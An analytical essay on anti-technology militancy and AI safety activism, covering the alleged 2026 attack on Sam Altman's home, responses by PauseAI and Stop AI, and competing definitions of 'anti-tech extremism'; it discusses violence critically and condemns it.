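One reason for the lack of cases is probably that few people outside the field could name a safety researcher. An attacker who wants publicity would get more of it by targeting a famous chief executive. Obscurity offers little protection, however, since Kaczynski and the Mexican eco-extremists both attacked academics the public had never heard of. The field is also becoming better known as governments and companies give it more to do.

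### How a doctrine that blames all researchers would class them

Lubrano reports that people who justify attacks on researchers often cite the researchers' crucial role in sustaining technological civilisation. This justification rests on what researchers do rather than what they intend, so it would make no practical difference whether they served the system knowingly or were duped into it. A chemist who hates the arms industry would be as guilty as one who loves it if their discoveries were equally useful.

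By this test, a safety researcher at an AI company fares badly. The Adlershof letter condemned businesses for stabilising the system, and making AI reliable enough for hospitals and banks to use would count as stabilising it. A researcher who protects models from theft or sabotage would look like someone guarding the system.

The same militants also distrust anything that makes technology look responsible. The Vulkangruppe attacked Tesla, which sells electric cars as a remedy for the harm petrol cars do, and called the energy transition a smokescreen. The Adlershof letter dismissed "sustainability" as a distraction. Anyone who thinks this about green technology would very likely think the same about safe AI. They would probably see a company's safety department as serving the system, though they might see a junior employee there as having been deceived.

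Kaczynski's treatment of David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, suggests that a researcher's private doubts would count for little with an attacker. Gelernter ended his 1991 book *Mirror Worlds* with a debate about whether the computer systems it described would be good for people. Kaczynski badly injured him with a bomb in 1993, and in a letter two years later mocked him for using the book's epilogue to justify his research by calling such developments inevitable. Gelernter was not a safety researcher, but many people in AI safety argue similarly that others will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be involved.

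The doctrine's obvious weakness is that nearly everybody helps to sustain technological civilisation, and electricians and nurses do so more directly than most academics. Anyone who blames researchers for this must either blame everyone, as the eco-extremists did, or choose whom to blame by some other criterion. The Vulkangruppe chose partly by wealth. It apologised to poorer residents of south-west Berlin but wrote that its sympathy for the owners of villas was "limited". That criterion would also count against a well-paid researcher at an AI company, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

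Some safety researchers are harder to classify as allies or opponents of the attackers. A researcher who publishes evidence that a military AI system is too dangerous to use makes that system harder to sell, and shares a concern with the people who attacked the site at Meudon. The attackers ought to count this researcher as an ally if they judged only by effects, but they might not read the paper if they judged people by their employer or funding.

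## Where fear of extinction by AI and hostility to technology meet

The militants who attacked Adlershof and Meudon gave surveillance, war and energy as their reasons, and none of them is known to have mentioned extinction. The man prosecutors accuse of firebombing the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026 had written about extinction at length and spent time in the online forums of two campaigns against advanced AI. His case raises the question of whether people who fear that AI will kill everyone and people who reject technology belong to the same movement.

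### Four points of comparison

The two camps come closest on the harm they fear. Pause campaigners usually worry about AI escaping control, while anti-tech revolutionaries fear technology even when it works. But some AI safety researchers also worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence without an AI takeover, because companies, governments and armies stop needing them. This is very close to Kaczynski's argument about superfluous people, although the researchers hope better institutions could prevent it.

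Some campaigners who fear extinction by AI also object to things that even a perfectly safe AI could do. Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, said in one of its press releases that he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in their jobs and in making scientific discoveries.

They are much further apart on the technology they oppose. PauseAI wants to halt only the most powerful AI models, and Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence. Either demand would leave tractors, antibiotics and most existing software in place. The difference is easy to miss at a protest, because both camps have reason to target data centres and their placards seldom mention other technology.

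The groups' goals differ greatly. If the world's governments agreed to ban superintelligence and found a way to enforce the ban, Stop AI could declare success and dissolve. PauseAI would probably want researchers to use the time to make AI safe, while Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR) would still have nearly all of its work to do.

The camps are much harder to tell apart by their tactics. PauseAI accepts only lawful protest, while Stop AI's founders wanted illegal civil disobedience. On the anti-technology side, ATR blocks conferences, while Wilderness Front says it supports nothing illegal. Stop AI's tactics are therefore closer to ATR's than to PauseAI's. The camps do disagree about the state, because a ban on superintelligence needs governments strong enough to inspect data centres, and an anti-tech revolution would eliminate the industry those governments depend on.

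A violent attack on an AI executive is therefore weak evidence of which camp the attacker comes from. To identify the camp, one has to look at what he feared, what he wanted to stop and what he hoped would happen afterwards.

### The attack on Altman's home

*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the attacker set fire to a gate at Altman's house at about 4 a.m. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from suburban Houston, allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Altman wrote that day that fear of AI was justified, but asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

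The police found a document on Moreno-Gama. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says that its first part, titled "Your Last Warning", advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, some of whom it listed. He also allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, asked others to join him, and emailed a version of the document to his former college. The U.S. Attorney said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

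Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecution. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries a sentence of five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. In the state case, he pleaded not guilty in May to charges that include attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that a judge had set the preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Both cases were then pending, and the law presumes him innocent.

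His public defender, Diamond Ward, has called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She says he was suffering from acute psychosis. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution, but in July she said the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. Investigators have also considered whether he had help, and were trying to identify a young woman who had telephoned his hotel on his behalf (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

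### Was he against technology or only against AI?

Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI, interviewed Moreno-Gama in January 2026, about ten weeks before the attack. He had grown up watching YouTube, first following the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later supporting Bernie Sanders. He said the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy drew him into the subject of AI, and that their opponents mostly lacked good answers. All three warn that AI could cause human extinction, but none wants to abolish modern technology.

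Moreno-Gama's essay *A Eulogy for Man* is the best public evidence of what else he believed. Much of it would have appalled Kaczynski, who valued wild nature because nobody managed it. Moreno-Gama treats nature as a place of endless killing and humanity as its one unlikely exception. He wants people to stop hunting bears, find a substitute for meat and eventually relieve animals of the pain they inflict on each other. He dreams of green pastures where "the gears of change, destruction and death halt for a moment". Protecting deer from wolves across a continent would probably take a great deal of advanced technology.

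He doesn't reject artificial minds in principle either. He calls AI "miraculous" to watch, and writes that if other intelligent beings were like us, we would have no reason not to coexist. Alignment researchers are trying to meet roughly that condition. But eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that in later posts he described AI as a competitor with which people could not safely coexist. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been writing about the AI that companies were actually building.

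One passage does resemble Kaczynski's theory. Moreno-Gama argues that an intelligent species would probably be more efficient as a ruthless "hivemind" interested only in multiplying and surviving than if it had individual experience. Kaczynski similarly expected competition to strip love and compassion from human-machine hybrids. But the idea that selection favours ruthless minds is also common in AI safety, so Moreno-Gama could easily have found it there.

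They differ more clearly over who is to blame. Moreno-Gama writes that AI is coming because "a few insecure men at the top" decided it should, and he allegedly ended the document that police found with a letter urging Altman to redeem himself if he survived. That appeal makes sense only if Altman's choices matter. On Kaczynski's theory, a less scrupulous rival would soon replace a repentant chief executive, just as one would replace a king who spared his forest. Insurrectionary anarchists do blame elites, but they also want to abolish the state, and nothing in Moreno-Gama's essay suggests that he wanted to.

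The alleged target list fits this reading, since it reportedly contained only people who run or fund AI companies. Kaczynski's three murder victims were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist.

The strongest sign of anti-tech belief is the name he used online, "Butlerian Jihadist". Dee's *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* traces the name to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and from there to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 satire about a country that outlaws machines. In *Dune*, the Butlerian Jihad is a holy war against thinking machines. People keep their spaceships, energy shields and atomic weapons, so the name suits a violent opponent of AI better than an opponent of all technology.

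His remarks about Luigi Mangione are even weaker evidence. Police arrested Mangione in December 2024 over the killing of Brian Thompson, who ran the insurer UnitedHealthcare. When a Longview reporter asked Moreno-Gama to explain a post about violence, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". In the later interview, he said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that many people could excuse it. When the interviewer asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference.

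Fortune (2024) reported that an account with Mangione's name and photograph had given Kaczynski's manifesto four out of five stars on a book review website. This is weak evidence of a connection between Moreno-Gama and Kaczynski, because most people know of Mangione because of health insurance, and Moreno-Gama's comments were about killing executives and how the public reacts to it. Those comments are relevant to the means he might accept but have almost no bearing on what he thought of technology.

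Dee, by contrast, sees the attack as part of a "pulse of anti-modernity" that also includes the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home. In her view, attackers who feel the future has no place for them take their slogans from whatever is available, and their despair matters more than the slogans.

This theory may explain well why some young men become violent, but it is too broad as an account of what they believe. The Palm Springs bomber thought it was wrong to bring people into the world, while Moreno-Gama, in his essay, celebrated eight billion people waking up that morning and choosing life. If both men count as enemies of modernity regardless of what they wrote, their writing could never be evidence against the theory.

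If he was psychotic in April, a document from that month may be a poor guide to his settled opinions. The January interview is probably a better one, because the interviewer found him earnest and cogent.

The present evidence suggests that he believed AI would cause human extinction and hated the people he held responsible, but little of it shows that he opposed technology in general. Investigators have the whole document, which reportedly had three parts, and any discussion in it of farming, medicine or industry could change that assessment. So could notes on Kaczynski or Zerzan among his papers, or a message saying what he would think of an AI that was proven safe. The courts may never settle the matter, because a prosecutor can prove attempted murder by showing that he meant to kill, without showing what he thought of technology in general.

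### How PauseAI and Stop AI responded

PauseAI began in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. It took its name from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Stop AI split from it. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protest. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out". Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

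PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack without reservation. Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but the moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, the group's usual practice after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

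Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone firmly told him it would, and he stopped posting.

Stop AI had a harder time distancing itself from violence because of events the previous November. Callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. He had allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

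PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar argument to Goldman, saying that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful movement for two years and allegedly attacked anyway. Stop AI's rule against violent talk seems to have made him leave its forum without changing his mind. Anyone these groups did talk out of violence would not appear in the news, though, so one failure can't show that the argument is wrong.

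Some critics think the campaigns share the blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter about AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even when it doesn't call for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Lubrano told Goldman it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups.

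The AI safety blogger Zvi takes a position in between in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He thinks people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so, because it is a claim about cause and effect. But he wants them to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He criticised PauseAI for not taking its rhetoric seriously enough, and called a statement by Reichstadter "quite bad". This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because people can respond in many ways to hearing that a technology is dangerous, but calling a named person a mass murderer comes close to suggesting violence against them.

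Zvi also collected posts by people who claim that anyone who really expected extinction would support violence, so those who condemn violence must be insincere. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, answered, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

To put his point in numbers, if an action changes humanity's chance of survival by Δp and the value at stake is V, the expected effect is V × Δp. A larger V magnifies the effect but can't make a harmful action helpful. If an attack made governments less willing to listen to safety campaigners and so lowered the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be eight million of the eight billion lives at stake. Someone sure that violence would work could still reject this calculation, which is one reason Zvi insists that violence would be immoral even if it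 were effective.

### Who approved of it

Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that some users of X and Reddit praised or excused the attack. Zvi thought the worst reaction was in the comments on an Instagram post, where members of the general public cheered for reasons unrelated to extinction. One person in an anti-AI Reddit group predicted more such incidents if AI kept turning being human into a commodity. Kingsnorth might share that complaint, though he would respond with prayer. The complaint is different from the fear that a superintelligence could escape its makers.

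The approval that Duffy and Zvi describe came from individual users, not from anti-tech organisations. The organisations' theories are the only guide to what they should think of the attack. An endorsement would contradict Wilderness Front's promise to support nothing illegal and ATR's claim to be non-violent. A strict follower of Kaczynski's later theory would also expect the attack to achieve very little, because OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its competitors would carry on. Insurrectionary anarchists would have the fewest objections, since they already attack people and property in the hope that others will do the same, though the attacker's belief that Altman could redeem himself might have puzzled even them.

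### Yudkowsky among the neo-Luddites

In February 2024, two years before the attack, a Guardian feature grouped Yudkowsky with neo-Luddites. The label is loosely accurate, because he wants the world to stop building the most powerful AI systems. He has been blunter about this than almost anyone, calling in a 2023 Time essay for an international ban that governments would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary.

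Calling Yudkowsky a neo-Luddite misrepresents his reasons. The neo-Luddites Chellis Glendinning and Kirkpatrick Sale wanted simpler tools on a local scale. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to help bring about a superintelligence that would be good for people, and turned against building one when he concluded that nobody knew how to do it safely. He still hopes that people will live much longer. Most neo-Luddites would also be alarmed by his suggestion of using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment.

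The Guardian grouped Yudkowsky with opponents of technology, but Kaczynski had placed him among the technophiles, using Yudkowsky's institute as his example when he ridiculed their efforts to make AI "friendly". Kaczynski's label fits Yudkowsky's ideals better, while The Guardian's fits his politics better. The politics may matter more to a government deciding whether to license a data centre.

His change of mind also shows how someone can come close to the anti-tech position on AI without ever adopting other anti-tech views. The other well-documented shifts are smaller. Kirchner and Reichstadter went from PauseAI to a more radical campaign against AI, and Kirchner's remark about jobs and science suggests that he cared about more than extinction, but Stop AI did not become a campaign against industry. In the other direction, CounterVortex and ATR have borrowed warnings about extinction without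 joining a pause campaign.

### Whether AI safety wants anti-tech allies

Joint events have so far brought together people who object to AI for different reasons. PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug in London in February 2026, and Stop AI took part in a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco the following month. Protesters at both called for AI to be slowed or stopped, which people can support without wanting to give up any other technology. It is harder for AI safety campaigners to decide whether to welcome people who want to give up all other technology too.

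The obvious argument for a broad coalition is that governments respond to large movements. Few people will march over a technical argument about training methods, but many more will march over their jobs, electricity bills or children. Their efforts can add up even if their reasons differ. If residents stop a company from building a data centre because of its water use, the company has less computing power for training models, at least until it finds another site.

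This is a good argument for working with translators, parents and neighbours of data centres. It is a much weaker argument for an alliance with anti-tech revolutionaries, who are few and whose full programme would frighten most people in those groups. PauseAI says most people already support a pause. If so, PauseAI has more to lose from alarming its existing supporters than to gain from recruiting a few hundred people who want to abolish electricity.

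Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make the moderate wing of a movement more credible. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. A company that refused to meet a moderate group last year may decide it would rather deal with that group than with the radicals. But moderates benefit only if outsiders can tell the two wings apart. A pause campaigner who shares a platform with ATR would no longer look like the reasonable alternative to it, so the effect is a reason for pause campaigners to keep their distance from ATR.

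Differences over goals would cause trouble as soon as a coalition began to win. Suppose a government offered to ban new models above a certain size, exempt AI that helps design medicines, and pay for alignment research during the ban. PauseAI could accept most of that, since it describes its aim as "the safe development of AI". ATR would have to denounce the exemption and the research as ways of keeping the technological system going. Each side would discover that the other had been using it. Under Kaczynski's rule for working with radical environmentalists, ATR would have planned to use PauseAI from the start.

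Credibility matters especially to pause campaigners because they depend on people inside the technological system. In its statement, PauseAI appeals to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, members of Congress, the Bank of England and AI developers. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and had to switch between that work and questions about a man who had held no role in her group. PauseAI US already vets its volunteers and controls its messages tightly to avoid association with extreme views. Admitting organisations that admire Kaczynski would undermine that effort.

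Some people inside AI companies share this worry. After the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was not responsible and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all of AI's critics together as "doomers". He later said that Lehane's full remarks had given him a better impression. Safety researchers who want to raise concerns at work have an interest in being distinguished from other critics, and a joint campaign with anti-tech revolutionaries would make that harder.

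The risk of violence is harder to assess. Most anti-tech organisations that operate openly reject it, and Moreno-Gama seems to have reached his views through AI safety arguments, without help from any of these organisations. Excluding ATR would not have kept him out of PauseAI's server. Still, admiration for Kaczynski, who killed people, is common among anti-tech revolutionaries. A coalition that included them would regularly have to explain whether it admired Kaczynski himself or only his book. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, already fears that further attacks will discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement.

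Campaigners can get most of the benefits of a broad coalition by agreeing on one demand and a rule against violence, and leaving everything else open. PauseAI could then protest at a proposed data centre with a farmer who needs the water and a novelist who fears for the human soul, without having to agree about other technologies. The organisers would have no good reason to turn away an ATR member who obeyed the rule, though there would be several good reasons to leave ATR's name off the poster.

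## "Anti-tech extremism" as a label and whom it covers

American officials now write about "anti-tech violent extremism", and scholars of terrorism use similar terms. A narrow definition covers only people who want to destroy technology by force, but a broad one could include anyone who carries a placard outside a data centre. PauseAI can't decide how the police classify it or ATR, even if it leaves ATR's name off its posters.

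### Wanting to eradicate technology

Lubrano defines anti-technology extremists by their aim of eradicating technology. In *War Against Technology*, he adds that they must pursue this aim through violence, which excludes movements that want to dismantle the technological system by legal or non-violent methods. He thinks treating both groups alike would backfire, because it would seem to confirm what the violent group already says about surveillance and oppression.

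AI safety campaigners are not extremists under this definition, because they don't want to eradicate technology and nearly all of them reject violence. A definition based on beliefs about the future would be much more likely to include them. Lubrano also considers a sense of approaching apocalypse typical of anti-technology extremists, and many safety researchers expect a catastrophe.

Lubrano doesn't apply the definition consistently. He cites the attack on Sam Altman's home and the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home as evidence that anti-technology terrorism can involve people without ties to any ideology or network. Nothing public shows that either attacker wanted to eradicate technology, and Moreno-Gama's essay suggests that he didn't. Lubrano seems to have classified these attacks by their targets, which is understandable because an attacker's target is visible while his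 aims may never become known. But it means that someone who acts violently on the fears of AI safety campaigners can count as an anti-technology terrorist without opposing technology in general.

### Starting from grievances

In the April 2026 CTC Sentinel article, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a professor at the Royal Military College of Canada, asks how AI might create the conditions in which political violence has arisen before, rather than offering a rival definition of extremism.

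He sorts grievances about AI into three groups. Economic grievances include lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the water and electricity that data centres use. Grievances about state power include weak regulation, surveillance and the use of AI in war. Personal and social grievances include cases in which a chatbot has harmed someone's child. He expects some people with these grievances to turn violent without ever joining the anarchist, eco-extremist and ecofascist circles that Lubrano studies.

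Veilleux-Lepage's main idea is the "accountability gap". Suppose an AI system refuses a disabled man's claim for benefits. The clerk who sends the letter didn't make the decision, the engineers who built the system had never heard of him, and the official who bought it approved only the contract. The man has been seriously harmed, but he can't identify anyone who chose to harm him. Veilleux-Lepage argues that anger like his may turn towards people and buildings that visibly represent AI, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a local politician or a data centre.

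This differs from what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", in which the blame for a machine's failure falls on an operator who had little control over it. An accountability gap leaves no such obvious person to blame, so it is harder to predict whom an angry person will blame.

Veilleux-Lepage presents the idea as a theory. He writes that he does not test hypotheses on a representative dataset or predict when violence will happen. He relies on historical analogies, comparisons with other movements and a few early cases involving AI, mostly from North America, Britain and Western Europe. He also says grievances are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence.

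The two American attacks that open Veilleux-Lepage's article fit poorly with the accountability gap. The councillor, Ron Gibson, had publicly supported the data centre, and Altman runs OpenAI, so neither was a substitute for a decision-maker whom nobody could find. Veilleux-Lepage also draws on older research which found that people are more likely to act on their discontent when they have a named person to blame. His theory can therefore explain an attack whether blame is clear or unclear, which makes it hard to refute. A fair test would compare whether officials or software led to more threats when they caused similar harms, such as refusing benefit claims.

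### AI safety as a source of grievance

Veilleux-Lepage treats the fear of extinction by AI separately from the other grievances because the harm hasn't happened yet. Whether this fear leads anyone to violence depends on how credible the warning seems and whether lawful ways of preventing the disaster seem unavailable. He suggests that Moreno-Gama, if the allegations are true, may be an example.

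Veilleux-Lepage also worries about disenchanted AI researchers, who might come to believe they had helped build something catastrophic, though he acknowledges that no AI researcher is known to have committed or planned political violence. Edward Snowden lost faith in his employer and leaked documents because he expected publicity to bring about change. Veilleux-Lepage thinks an AI researcher might skip going public, having concluded that no institution could act in time. So far, the researchers who have left AI companies over safety have acted more like Snowden than like saboteurs. They resign and warn the public, which suggests they think the public can still do something.

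Veilleux-Lepage's most uncomfortable claim for people in AI safety is that an attacker could use their work without distorting it. Kaczynski drew on social theorists such as Jacques Ellul, whom few people had read. Somebody today could draw on Senate testimony or an AI company's safety documents, in which experts describe the danger, say who is responsible and admit that governments have failed to control it. Veilleux-Lepage says the attacker would only have to add that lawful channels are closed and that he must therefore act himself.

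I think he would also have to believe that violence would reduce the danger and that it would be morally permissible. Zvi rejects both beliefs, and Soares challenges the first in his remark about bad strategies. A reader of AI safety research would have to make several assumptions that most of its authors dispute before concluding that the risk of extinction justifies a firebombing.

Veilleux-Lepage doesn't want governments to treat AI safety campaigners as suspects. He calls demands for stronger safety measures legitimate and warns that surveillance of AI safety communities would probably radicalise people. But he also advises security agencies to track grievances instead of ideologies, and lists "accountability language" among the things to look for. Campaigners who want AI companies to answer for the risks they take use that language constantly, so it's hard to see how an agency could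 follow this advice without monitoring those campaigners.

### The American documents

In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*, the agencies were turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists" in response to the growing backlash against AI. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes official concern about public anger over AI, data centres and job losses.

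One of the documents came from New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, whose analysts warned of widespread unrest as AI use grows. They used "anti-tech violent extremism" for a range of ideologies they considered threatening. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the term doesn't appear in any of the public guides to domestic extremism from the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which leaves protesters with nowhere to look up whether it applies to them.

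According to the same account, fusion centres across the country were monitoring constitutionally protected gatherings and events, including protests against data centres and the "Tesla Takedown" protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government. Tesla Takedown is an odd thing to find in documents about hostility to technology, because someone could join out of dislike for Musk's politics without objecting to technology.

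The word "violent" makes the agencies' category look narrow, and there is real violence to study, since people have fired at a politician's house and thrown a firebomb at an executive's. The police may also have good reasons to know about a peaceful protest, such as managing traffic or protecting the protesters, but those reasons don't explain why analysts would discuss it alongside extremism. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reports critics' fear that this could lead to surveillance and the criminalisation of peaceful opposition.

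### The objection and the scholars' reply

Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, two academics in London, set out the objection at greater length in a Jacobin essay, *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists*. They point out that a teacher who doubts that AI helps pupils learn has little in common with a novelist suing over copyright or a town worried about its water. If officials call all of them anti-tech, people ask what sort of person complains about water instead of whether the town is short of it. Hillman and Couldry compare this to American anti-communism during the Cold War, which discredited many critics of the government who were not communists.

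This is a good objection to monitoring data-centre protests as a form of extremism. It is weaker against the scholars, since none of the three critics in the example wants to eradicate technology. Hillman and Couldry also say little about the difference between the label "anti-tech" and the phrase "anti-tech violent extremist activity", which they quote from the intelligence bulletins. An agency could use the longer phrase responsibly if it waited for some sign of violence before applying it.

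Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage largely agree with them about ordinary critics. At a George Washington University event in summer 2026, both warned against equating organised opposition to data centres, or calls to regulate AI, with anti-tech extremism. The National reports that Lubrano said people harmed by progress have every right to help shape it. Veilleux-Lepage put some of the blame on technology executives, saying they inflame grievances by describing AI as inevitable and then dismiss regulation as a concession to extremists.

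He cited New York's temporary moratorium on data centres as a better response. Pausing construction while the state studies the effects on water and the environment, and publishes the results, would narrow the accountability gap. He didn't extend this to AI models, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If a government paused the training of larger models and published its own safety tests, people who feared those models would know who was responsible for the decision to continue. If his theory is right, PauseAI's main demand could help prevent violence.

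The US government has since moved in the opposite direction. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reported a Justice Department warning that people risked prosecution if they furthered a foreign power's goals in any public activity, including demonstrations, without notifying the government. Two days earlier, President Trump had begun posting that opposition to AI was a treasonous conspiracy leading back to China. The Justice Department named no particular protests, so Klippenstein was inferring that it meant opponents of AI. If he is right, the "foreign agent" label is broader than "anti-tech violent extremism", because it doesn't require violence.

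Companies have an interest in monitoring their critics too. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists.

### Applying the definitions

Anti-Tech Resistance has exactly the aim Lubrano describes, but it is non-violent, so it falls outside his category of people who seek that aim by force. He might still call its ideas extreme, since he accepts that some extremist critiques of technology are non-violent.

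Veilleux-Lepage's framework is less helpful for understanding ATR. The group complains about military AI and lost jobs, as his theory would predict, but it would want to close the factories even if AI had never harmed anyone. It doesn't face an accountability gap either, because it already has a complete theory of what is to blame. American analysts monitor much milder protests, so they would probably take an interest in ATR if it were active in their cities.

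PauseAI wants to halt only one kind of technology and accepts only lawful protest, so it meets neither of Lubrano's conditions. Veilleux-Lepage would also call its campaign legitimate, but the fear behind it is one of the grievances he tells agencies to watch. The fusion centres were reportedly monitoring lawful gatherings of people with critical views on technology, so a PauseAI march could attract their attention even if no one there opposed technology as a whole.

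Protect Martindale Brightwood, a neighbourhood group in Indianapolis, formed to oppose the data centre that Gibson supported. Neither scholar would call its members extremists for opposing it, but the fusion centres monitored protests like theirs. When somebody shot at Gibson's home, the group condemned the shooting and said it would not let violence "define this movement" (Mirror Indy, 2026).

Other opponents in the city have turned to elections. Organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned in April that councillors who went against their constituents on data centres could expect a fight, and by December the issue was driving campaigns against sitting councillors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). Veilleux-Lepage's theory implies this should make violence less likely, because people who hope to vote a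 councillor out still have a lawful way to get what they want.

### The Indianapolis shooting

The shooting is the hardest case because little is known about it. Somebody fired at Gibson's front door at about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. Neither was hurt, though WDBO reports that the bullets struck a few steps from the table where the boy had played with Lego the day before. The police called it an isolated, targeted incident. When CBS News covered the case that week, the FBI was assisting and the police had not identified a suspect. There appears to have been no public report of an arrest since.

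Lubrano includes the shooter among people who lack ties to particular ideologies or networks, but nobody has identified the shooter, so such ties can't be ruled out. The note could have been left by a follower of Kaczynski, a neighbour who likes technology but fears a higher electricity bill, or someone with a private grudge against Gibson who wanted to mislead the police.

Veilleux-Lepage's framework fits the shooting better because it requires only a grievance about AI or its infrastructure. The note seems to express one, but his interpretation depends on the note being sincere. He also predicts that angry people will turn to local officials, who are easier to reach than executives and have visibly approved something. Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher, told reporters after the shooting that anti-tech, anti-government and pro-environment ideas had all made data centres a target. Any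 of the three could explain this attack.

An arrest would show how much the definitions differ. If the shooter wanted to end industrial society, both scholars and the agencies could reasonably use the case. If he was a resident angry about noise, Lubrano's definition should exclude him. Veilleux-Lepage could still use the case as violence arising from a grievance about AI, and American analysts would probably still call it anti-tech violent extremism.

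### What nobody can count yet

These disagreements make it impossible to say how many anti-technology attacks there have been. There is no comprehensive database, so Lubrano wants researchers to review existing databases and reclassify attacks that analysts filed under other causes.

They would have to agree on a definition first. His own timeline includes five incidents from the first ten days of April 2026: the arrest in Rome, the attacks in Pisa and around Bourges, the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home. All five belong in a count of attacks and plots connected with hostility to some technology. If the count includes only people known to have wanted to eradicate technology by force, only the Rome case clearly qualifies, and police made that arrest before any attack took place.

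Motives can also be mixed. According to The National, the US Justice Department said that opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives behind a foiled plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June. A researcher would have to decide whether one motive among several is enough to classify the plan as anti-tech extremism.

Europol's figures don't show how many attacks were motivated by opposition to technology. Lubrano reports that left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 per cent of the terrorist attacks Europol recorded for 2023, 26 per cent for 2024 and 36 per cent for 2025, including failed and foiled attempts. Those percentages include an anarchist who burns a police car because he hates the police, even if he has no objection to technology, but exclude an ecofascist who burns a phone mast because he hates technology.

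The percentages depend on how many attacks everyone else carried out, so they don't even show whether anarchists were becoming more active. If anarchists carried out 18 attacks in each of two years while the total rose from 50 to 70, their share would fall from 36 to 26 per cent.

Counting attacks by target is more reliable, but it doesn't show the attackers' motives. Veilleux-Lepage cites a dataset of 194 attacks on American infrastructure between 1970 and mid-2025, which shows that such attacks long predate chatbots. The total is weak evidence of hostility to technology, because a white supremacist may attack a substation in the hope of starting a race war, and an extortionist may do it for money.

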